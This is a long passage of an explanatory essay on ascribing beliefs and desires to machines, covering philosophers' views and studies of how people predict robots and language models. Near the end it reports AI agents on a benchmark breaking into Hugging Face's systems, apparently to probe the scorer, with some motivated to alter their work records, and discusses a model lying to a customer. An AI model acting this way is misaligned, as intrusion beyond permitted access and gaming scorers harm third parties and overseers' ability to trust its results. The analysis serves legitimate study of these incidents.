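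Dennett can accept Block's first answer with little change to his view. He never denied that people could learn about a mind by looking inside, and the intentional stance still works on every conversational machine anyone could build. But Block's machine is awkward for mild realism. "It answers as Aunt Bertha would" is vastly shorter than the machine's list, so the pattern is real by Dennett's own test. He has to say either that the machine has Aunt Bertha's beliefs or that a real pattern isn't always enough for belief.

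Newell's account suggests a different reply: Block's machine has knowledge for an hour but is not intelligent. He could allow it knowledge because he defined knowledge by what an observer can predict from it. He could still deny that it is intelligent because he held that a full description of an intelligent system also needs the symbol level, and he thought that a simple procedure could produce only fairly uninteresting knowledge. Interesting knowledge has to come from a process that generates just what the task requires. But he later remarked that a system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system, which is a problem for this reply because, for one hour, Block's machine approximates one as well as Aunt Bertha does.

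McCarthy's criteria don't clearly exclude the machine either, even though they refer to its internal states. In the tree version, its state is its current place in the tree. If the tester has mentioned that her sister lives in Leeds, we can match every later place on that branch with the belief that the sister lives in Leeds, and the machine's replies will fit. Fodor's requirement does exclude the machine, because the tester could have mentioned Leeds in many ways, each on a different branch, and no single part of the machine carries the information from all of them to the replies that depend on it.

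### What the disputes change in practice

Suppose a library has two machines that answer visitors' typed questions. One stores facts, such as the closing time, and works out its answers from them. The other is a small version of Block's machine, and stores a separate reply to each of the ten thousand questions that visitors have asked before. Both tell people that the library closes at five. A visitor who asks one of those questions can predict either machine's answer by assuming that it believes this, whether Newell, Dennett, Fodor or Searle is right.

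The difference matters to a librarian who wants to know why a machine told someone not to come at ten to five. In the first machine, a single stored fact helps cause this answer and hundreds of others, much as Fodor requires. In the second, each answer has its own cause, and "it believes we close at five" only summarizes what the answers have in common.

When the library starts closing at six, she can correct the first machine by changing one entry. To correct the second, she has to find and change every reply that depended on the old time. If she misses some, the machine will tell some visitors five and others six, and she can no longer describe it as having a single belief about the closing time. Someone who agrees with Searle that neither machine really believes anything would make the same corrections, even though they would disagree with McCarthy about whether the machines understand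 the visitors, and that disagreement may matter a great deal to them.

Then a visitor asks a new question. His train gets in at 5.40, the walk takes 15 minutes, and he wants to know whether he can still return a book. If the first machine can do the arithmetic, the librarian can predict from its belief about the closing time that it will say yes. The second machine has no stored reply, and she can't predict what it will do from its ten thousand good answers.

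## How well people predict machines by ascribing knowledge to them

The librarian can predict what her first machine will tell the man on the 5.40 train by doing the sum herself. Newell's observer predicts an agent in the same way, by imagining that he has its knowledge and goals and seeing what he would do. The man in the restaurant could rely on this method because his friend saw the same streets as he did and found the same things easy. A machine may see different things from its observer and find different things easy.

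Evidence that people ascribe mental states to machines does not show that doing so makes their predictions more accurate. Someone can say that a robot wants a ball and still be wrong about where the robot will reach for it.

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, measured only whether people ascribe mental states. They gave 106 Italian speakers 34 short stories about the humanoid robot iCub, each told in three photographs. Below each story were two explanations of what iCub did, a mechanical one that might mention calibration and a mental one that might mention curiosity. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible. On a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental), the average was 40.73, but the averages for single stories ran from 10 to 78. Most participants had no experience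 with robots, and their answers tended to fall near one end of the scale or the other.

Marchesi and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict what iCub would do next. Their questionnaire also supplied the mental explanations, so it can't show how often people would have thought of them unprompted. It didn't include a human for comparison, because explaining a person's behaviour by the calibration of their motors would sound absurd. In other surveys, according to *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, people rated a robot's behaviour as about as intentional as the same behaviour in a human, but they too were judging pictures and written descriptions.

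### A ball behind a curtain

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested how people predict a robot's behavior in four experiments with 155 participants. Participants watched videos in which an experimenter puts a ball in the left of two baskets in front of a humanoid robot. He pulls a curtain across the robot's view and silently moves the ball to the right basket. Someone then asks the robot where the ball is, and it points. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at just before it moved. A glance at the left arm meant that the participant expected the robot to point to the left basket, because it hadn't seen the ball move.

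Thirty people saw a version with a blackout curtain. The eye tracker recorded a glance from 13 of them, 11 of whom looked at the left arm. Another thirty saw a version with a transparent shower curtain, which a person could have seen through. Ten of them glanced at an arm, four at the left and six at the right, so the group showed no clear expectation.

Thellman and Ziemke concluded that people assume a robot's senses are like their own, so people would mispredict a robot that could see through blackout cloth. The shower curtain result doesn't fit this conclusion very well, because people imagining themselves in the robot's place should have expected it to see the ball. The blackout result also has a more ordinary explanation, since cameras usually can't see through blackout cloth either.

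In another experiment, the containers made distinctive noises, so a person behind the blackout curtain could have worked out by ear where the ball was. All eight recorded glances went to the same arm. Thellman and Ziemke took this to mean that people expected the robot to recognise the sounds. But the paper says it was the left arm, which means the opposite under its own coding, so the result is hard to use.

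The experiments have other weaknesses. The tracker detected a glance in only 38% of cases, and the robot had no working vision, so the experiments could not compare people's assumptions about its sight with a real ability.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to judge whether it can answer another. People draw similar conclusions about each other, since someone who can do college physics can almost certainly do long division. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

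For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict them fairly well after training on the data. According to BERT's predictions, people were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Some of the conclusions people drew from a model's answers were badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, one of the models that Vafa and colleagues tested, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of three players swapping positions in a football team, but failed on a nearly identical problem. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but answered incorrectly when asked whether it was clearly wrong to stab someone or to take away a son's games for skipping school. In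 each case, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second right.

To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues scored each estimate *b* by

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 came out best at 0.569, though someone who said 50% every time would score 0.5. With α = 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca came first at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

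That conclusion rests on a very small gap. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, the score is close to the average chance of failure that people assigned to the questions the model got wrong. The figures therefore imply that people gave either model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions that it went on to get wrong. The estimates in this comparison also came from BERT's imitation of the participants rather than from the participants themselves. All eight models are now old, so the study is more useful as evidence of how people generalise than as a record of those models' mistakes.

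Comparing people's predictions about a machine with their predictions about a human can help show where their expectations come from. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) made this comparison using 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but how hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers nevertheless gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Another 222 participants predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from 85% to 30%. People seem to have judged ChatGPT's chances by how hard they found each problem themselves, while assuming it was better at mathematics than the average person.

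Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar with a parenting chatbot, whose answers were mostly very good. If a mother asks which car seat to buy, neither advice on where to fit the seat nor advice on baby food helps her, but a person is much more likely to make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real errors that other parents had rated equally useless. After seeing errors that a person might have made, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% after seeing stranger errors.

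### Why the simulation fails

The clearest evidence that people use themselves as the model comes from choices with no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine choices about money, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet or to give to a stranger. Participants then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o made when told to choose for a user, and earned a bonus for coming within 10%. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals' predictions also followed their own choices. For example, people who gave more tended to expect GPT-4o to give more.

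He and colleagues later asked 300 new participants to predict other people instead. These participants projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, but predicted substantially more accurately.

A formula in the paper helps to explain how both can be true. The observer's prediction is

ρ × her own choice + (1 − ρ) × the average human choice + *r* × (the model's choice − the average human choice)

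Here ρ is how much she projects herself, and *r* is how far she allows for the model being unlike people. A perfect observer has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose that people bet 50 tokens on average, the model bets 80, and observers have ρ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2:

| Observer | Prediction for the model (correct answer: 80) | Prediction for the average person (correct answer: 50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would bet 20 herself | 41 | 35 |
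| Would bet 90 herself | 76 | 70 |
| Average over all observers | 56 | 50 |

When observers predict the average person, the last term disappears. They still make individual mistakes, but these cancel out. Their predictions of the model are also all biased towards what people do.

In all these experiments, observers seem to have had a reasonable idea of the machine's goal. Before the curtain went up in front of Thellman and Ziemke's robot, for example, 20 of 22 glances went to the arm nearer the ball, so people understood that it was trying to point at the ball. Observers go wrong when they have to fill in what the machine can perceive, what is difficult for it or how it weighs a risk. An observer who follows Newell's advice and uses her own mind for this will get answers that fit a human.

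People may also ascribe too much social understanding to robots. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) argues that robots act mainly on beliefs about their surroundings and have no working grasp of what others believe. A pedestrian might step in front of a delivery robot, expecting it to stop because it believes he hasn't seen it, but the robot probably has no such belief.

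GPT-4o is no longer a current model, and a newer one might make choices more like people's, which would reduce the errors that come from a low *r*. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own choices for longer, because people who differ will still make different predictions about the same answer.

### What makes predictions better

People can learn to predict a machine by watching it. Thellman and Ziemke showed people more of their curtain videos, but now the robot did the opposite of what people expected. It pointed to the right basket despite the blackout curtain, and to the wrong one despite the transparent curtain. People's predictions were correct 26% of the time in the first trial, 64% in the second and about 70% after that. But they may have improved without revising their ideas about the robot's eyesight, because simple rules like "it always points to the ball" or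 "it always points to the empty basket" would have given the same predictions.

General familiarity seems to help less. He and colleagues found no evidence that experienced AI users predicted GPT-4o more accurately than others. Their participants got no feedback on their predictions, whereas Thellman and Ziemke's saw the robot point each time.

Telling people what a machine can perceive has had mixed results. When Thellman and Ziemke gave participants this information about a robot in advance, 24 of 38 predictions were correct, compared with 16 of 36 without it. They found the difference non-significant and doubted that such information was much use. The improvement may still be real, given how few predictions there were, and the information clearly helped in the case of the blackout curtain.

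People can also ask a language model to explain itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without the model's own explanations. GPT-4 was almost three years old by then. The explanations raised participants' confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. People may therefore feel that they understand a machine and still be hardly better at predicting it.

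She may also be too hopeful. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted a chatbot's character from its system prompt (its standing instructions). Their predictions followed the measured traits in the right direction, but they expected more of the good traits and less of the bad ones than were measured. The measurements were of activity inside the network, so they are only indirect evidence of how the chatbot would treat people.

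People do very well if they have the right description. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked participants to predict what several algorithms would do and compared each person's idea of the algorithm with its real design. Participants whose idea matched the design completely were right 97.5% of the time. Finding the right description was harder than using it. For all but one of the algorithms, most participants had some other idea. Many of them still predicted well, so accurate predictions didn't show that someone had found the right description.

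### The comparison nobody seems to have made

Dreyfuss and Raux came closest to testing whether it helps to think of a machine in mental terms. They gave 117 participants a series of 60 mathematics problems and let them assign each one to a person or an AI. The AI solved 66% of the problems whether they were marked blue or green, while people solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones. After seeing the results of their choices, participants chose a person or the AI to do a final batch of each colour.

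About half of the participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers, and their instructions described it as doing things. The others saw a "black box" without these humanlike features. The best final choice was to give blue to people and green to the AI. In the black-box group, 73% chose this, compared with 55% in the other group, and 15% gave everything to the AI, compared with 34%.

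The experiment suggests that making a machine seem human can lead people to misjudge it, though the difference in best choices was barely statistically significant. It doesn't show that a mechanistic description works better than a mental one, because the black-box group learned nothing about the mechanism, and giving an AI a name isn't the same as ascribing beliefs to it. It also measured how well people assigned work, not whether they could predict particular answers.

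No known study, including those described here, gives some people a mental description of a machine and others a mechanistic one, then compares how accurately they predict it. Such a study could use the warehouse cart. One group would be told that the cart wants to deliver each parcel quickly and believes dock 3 is closed, a second would study its controller's rules, and a third would see only a record of its past turns. All three would then predict the cart's next hundred turns, including some made after someone had moved a dock.

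## Beliefs and desires in descriptions of language models

An experimenter can give someone the rules that control a warehouse cart, but nobody can turn a large language model's weights into rules a person could follow to predict its next reply. Anyone who wants to predict the model in ordinary use therefore has to rely on mental terms even more than McCarthy's users did.

A language model's own output makes it harder to describe the model in terms of beliefs and desires. A chess program prints only moves, so any talk of its beliefs comes from its opponent. A language model prints "I think", "I want" and "I'm worried that" because it learned to continue text written by people, who use such phrases constantly. McCarthy wanted a machine's assertions to count among its beliefs unless it had a goal that involved lying. But a model may defend vaccination in one conversation and in another, at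 a user's request, play a man who thinks vaccines contain microchips. It would be odd to say that the model believes what it said in both conversations, or that it lied to the second user.

### The network, the character and the conversation

One solution is to apply the two opinions to different things. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described a chatbot as playing a character, who can have beliefs, desires and emotions as a character in a play does. Users can then keep their everyday vocabulary and still remember that the system underneath isn't human. In a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan wrote that this framing allows anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

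Shanahan and his colleagues thought a model was more like an actor improvising than one who has learned a script in advance. At the start of a conversation, a model could produce many different characters, and each line of dialogue narrows the range. Suppose the model is playing a shopkeeper, and a user asks him where he grew up. He says Leeds. If the user reruns the conversation from the same point, he may say Cardiff, which fits everything before it equally well. An observer has grounds for ascribing one of these beliefs to him only after he answers, because the model then continues from a text that includes the answer.

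Models have changed since 2023 in ways that affect this account. Developers now train some of them towards a particular character, which narrows the range of characters they might play from the start. Many models also act as agents, running programs and sending messages with little supervision. An agent that plays a burglar while connected to real computers can actually steal, so its conduct can cause harm even if it is role-play.

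The philosopher David Chalmers has asked what users are talking to when they talk to a language model. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) reports that Chalmers considers the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual copy of the model that may be spread over several machines, and a thread, meaning a single sequence of exchanges. Congdon thinks the search for a physical location fails. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. This fits how companies run these systems, since different computers may produce successive replies in a conversation, and one computer may serve many users.

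Chalmers also says that such an entity has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief, whether or not it has a real one. Searle's phrase "as-if intentionality" describes much the same thing, but he used it to deny that machines have beliefs, while Chalmers's term leaves open whether they do.

In practice, people need to ascribe different things to the network, the character and the conversation:

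| What someone describes | A typical ascription | When it may stop holding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network | It knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia | After further training |
| The character | He dislikes his landlord | When the user asks the model to drop the part |
| The conversation | It thinks my train leaves at 5.40 | When the user starts a new conversation |

### What would make an ascription true

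Interpretationists think that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes this definition, and Goldstein and Lederman defended the view in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants. The view is close to Dennett's, and it lets people study a model's beliefs without understanding its weights.

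An interpretationist must specify whether she is describing the network or a character it plays. When the character is a vaccine sceptic, ascribing a belief in the microchips to him predicts his next few remarks very well, but ascribing it to the network would predict its other conversations very badly. The definition also has no standard for what counts as "well enough".

Other philosophers look for states inside the network that represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, review several theories of what makes a state represent something. Some require the state to carry information about the thing or have the right causal connection to it. Others require the relations among a system's states to mirror relations among the things they represent, or require the state to have the function of representing. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language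 models satisfy key conditions of all these theories. They treat the model's dispositions to act separately, because a mind with beliefs, desires and intentions needs more than representations.

Finding a state that represents something also doesn't show that it is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Suppose researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to detect from a network's internal activity whether the network treats a sentence as true. The probe should mostly be right on subjects the network has learned about. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris isn't in France" as false. It should work for chemistry as well as geography. And the network should use whatever the probe detects when it produces an answer. Herrmann and Levinstein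 draw on experiments that show the limits of relying on any one criterion. For instance, a probe could be accurate about common sentences only because it had learned to detect how common they are.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes *thought logging*. A thought logger would use facts about an AI system's algorithm, and perhaps its surroundings, to list as many as possible of the system's beliefs, desires and similar states over time. An entry might record that the system believes a file is missing and wants to find it. Extended versions would also record the system's reasons or the mechanism behind each state. Nobody can do this for people except piecemeal, mostly from their behaviour, and Chalmers acknowledges that building a thought logger for a machine would be far from trivial.

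A thought logger would have to include what McCarthy called a first-order structural definition of belief. Researchers would have to work out that definition for a network whose individual states nobody designed.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder found a way to measure how well a belief predicts a model's answers. They tested nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three fields. In the first, the models decided from a patient's records whether to test for chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out which of them is the werewolf. In the third, the models predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

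The researchers asked sixteen separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, for example that a certain player was the werewolf. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. If the model has a single degree of belief about the player, then one number, *z*, should account for all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder assumed that for each yes-or-no question

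log-odds of answering yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

where *b*, which has to be positive, sets how sharply the answers change as the belief grows stronger, and *a* and *b* together set the point at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no". They estimated *a* and *b* for each question from some of the cases. For a new case, they worked out *z* from the model's answers to one group of questions and predicted its answers to the rest.

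With the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on an index where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every pair of cases correctly. They scored much lower with weaker models. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave an observer over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

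The decisions were worded in several ways, which revealed a difference between strong and weak models. Suppose a bet gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. With probability *p* of disease, the average gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. The bet should therefore lead to the same decisions as an instruction to act if the probability is above 1/3, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they accepted a bet. These effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

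Even the weaker models were more likely to say yes as *z* rose, so Smolin and Wilder think people can usefully describe them as having degrees of belief. But these models cannot reliably express a degree of belief as a probability and then follow an instruction about it.

A spreadsheet could also pass this test. It could calculate a patient's risk and compare it with whatever threshold the user typed in, and one number would then account for all its decisions. As with Shoham's light switch, calling that number a belief would add little, because anyone can read the formula in the cell. For GPT-5.6 Terra, nobody has the formula, and the belief is the shortest useful description available. For the best models, predictions based on this description also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder tried a wording or a field they hadn't used to fit their formula. But their test covers only single decisions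 about a question with two possible answers, and most of what people ask models to do isn't like that.

Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a model's answers depend on the particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. An observer who had seen only one line of reasoning could usually still predict decisions that followed another, but less well. So what people call the model's belief about a patient comes partly from the network and the records, and partly from what the model has just written. To predict its decision in a particular conversation, it is better to ask for the probability in that conversation.

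### What models prefer

Assuming that a capable model's beliefs are mostly true helps an observer guess what it believes. This doesn't help with its desires, which are neither true nor false. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for desires in a model's choices, by testing whether its stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single scale of value.

Suppose a model says it prefers longer opening hours at a town's library to cheaper buses, and cheaper buses to new park benches. It should then prefer the longer hours to the benches. If it prefers the benches, its preferences form a cycle and no scale of value can fit them. A stricter test uses gambles. If longer hours are worth 10 to the model and benches 2, an even chance of one or the other should be worth 6, so the model should prefer the gamble to anything it values at 5.

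The paper reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and calls these preferences an emergent value system. It also warns that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it.

The finding gives an interpretationist a reason to ascribe preferences to capable models. But these are preferences about described outcomes, and a model that picks longer library hours in a questionnaire hasn't done anything to bring them about. Researchers still have to show that the scale inferred from its answers also predicts what the model does as an agent. A coherent set of choices also doesn't show whose preferences they are. A character played by the model would choose coherently too if it were consistent, and the user might be able to replace that character by asking for another.

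Smolin and Wilder also mention earlier studies in which different framings of the same problem led models to contradictory decisions, and others in which a model's actions didn't match its stated confidence. Such cases can be hard to interpret, as their own result about bets shows. A model that needs a higher probability before it bets may be failing to follow its instructions, or it may dislike gambling, which would be a coherent preference. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such effects are irrational. As with Alice's poker hand, an observer can explain the same answers by attributing to the model either different desires or a different ability to pursue them.

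### Knowing about the wall and walking into it

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, compared what a model does with what it reports and with what researchers can find inside it. They used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it received a text map of the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. The experiment covered 200 journeys and 3,194 decisions.

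The researchers trained probes on the network's internal activity to read the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether it had opened the door. They also asked the model directly about its situation. They estimated its goals by working backwards from its moves, as in inverse planning.

The model often had the information it needed. Before the model did any reasoning, the probes were right about the key and the door every time, even for situations that weren't in their training data. They placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues chose as illustrations, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked.

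To measure such mismatches, they calculated a *belief–action gap*, which is how much worse the chosen move is than the best move given the agent's own beliefs and values. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in one cell and a 20% chance that it is in the cell below:

| Move | Value in the upper cell | Value in the lower cell | Average value given the belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
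| Up | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Right | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 4.0 − 1.6 = 2.4. An agent that knew its cell could expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, so uncertainty about location accounts for a further loss of 0.8. That loss isn't a failure to act on a belief, and Okcu and colleagues count it separately.

The model's moves fitted its beliefs better when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The average gap between them was 0.268, compared with 0.467 when it had to choose at once. But its beliefs about the grid seemed vaguer after reasoning. The probes became less accurate, placing the agent within one cell only 60.8% of the time.

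Both parts of this result need some caution. The later probes used only the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reasoning, and the model could still use the map earlier in the text. The inferred values were also only rough estimates of the model's values. They predicted 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may therefore come from a bad estimate of the model's values. Even so, the same method worked considerably better when Okcu and colleagues used it to predict the best moves instead of the ones the model made.

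They also interrupted the reasoning in 1,276 decisions, at many points, to see which move the model would choose if it had to answer immediately. On average, its preferred move changed six times before settling, and in the median case it settled about halfway through the reasoning. This looks rather like the narrowing Shanahan described, with possible moves in place of possible characters. When the model announced a choice in its written reasoning, its preference had almost always settled already, typically more than 500 tokens earlier.

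The text does affect what the model does, however. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the start of its reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed the new text. Editing the network's internal activity during the reasoning had only a limited effect on the move. The probes could find the agent's position in the network, but this may not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, because what the probes found may not have guided the agent's moves.

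gpt-oss-20b is weaker than the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, and it had to make a whole series of moves. A stronger model might walk into fewer walls. Since the probes need access to a network's internal activity, outside researchers can run this kind of check only on models whose developers release the weights.

### Two motives for a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training had produced them.

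Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. Roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

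The order of events is good evidence for this. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers about two days before most of them joined the attack, so they could have stopped there if they had wanted only the answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, made the same point in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Many of the agents had also become confident that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they had little reason to expect that there was a legitimate solution to steal.

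A false belief explains why the agents carried on. They had concluded from a published paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. An observer who knew the agents' goal and the true facts about the scorer, but not what they believed about it, would have wrongly predicted that they would submit and stop.

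METR also had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, which hardly separates the two motives. When required to choose one main motive per agent, the classifier chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These counts are weaker evidence than the timing. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they thought the motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer had treated them.

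Neither motive explains all of the agents' behavior. The classifier found 21 agents that mentioned helping the others, and some agents had earlier risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Other agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help and only hoped to find something useful. The agents also differed from one another, although one unreleased model was behind most of the activity. One agent judged the attack malicious and decided not to take part. Agents that had already seen the answers thought this would disqualify them, so they had a reason to alter the records of their work, which other agents didn't have. An observer had to ascribe these beliefs to a particular agent with a particular history, because the model alone didn't determine them.

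The obvious test would be to run the agents again and tell some of them, truthfully, that nobody would check how they got their answers. If they wanted to pass and feared the scorer, they should submit their answers and leave other people's computers alone. If they wanted the solutions for some other reason, being told this should change their behavior little. METR couldn't run the main model, so the investigators had to rely on what the agents had already written and done.

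The agents' motive affects how the next benchmark should be designed. Hiding the solutions more carefully would have done little to stop agents that already had answers. Removing the impossible tasks and explaining the scoring might have done more, although OpenAI would still need to stop agents from reaching other companies' systems when they do have a reason to try.

### When behaviour isn't enough

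Many everyday predictions about a model don't require looking inside it. If a doctor wants to know whether a capable model will recommend a test, she can ask it how likely the disease is. To follow an agent through a long task, she should read what it has written so far and keep track of what that particular agent has been told. She should trust such predictions less for weak models, and for long series of actions, where nobody has yet tested whether a single belief predicts so many answers.

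Asking is less helpful when a user suspects that a model is trying to mislead her. If a model tells a customer that a product is in stock when it isn't, it may be mistaken or lying, and its statement would be the same either way. The customer could rephrase the question or offer the model a bet, but a model with a consistent goal of selling the product could answer consistently each time. A probe that found the correct stock level inside the network would be evidence that the model was lying.

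But it wouldn't be conclusive. gpt-oss-20b had the right information about the wall and walked into it, and nobody would say that it wanted to hit the wall. The model in the shop may likewise have the stock level in its network and not use it. To call the answer a lie, someone would have to show that the stock level affected what the model said, for example by changing it in the records and seeing whether the false answer appears only when the records show an empty shelf. A thought logger built from probes alone would list what the model has information about, but it wouldn't show which of that information affects what the model does.
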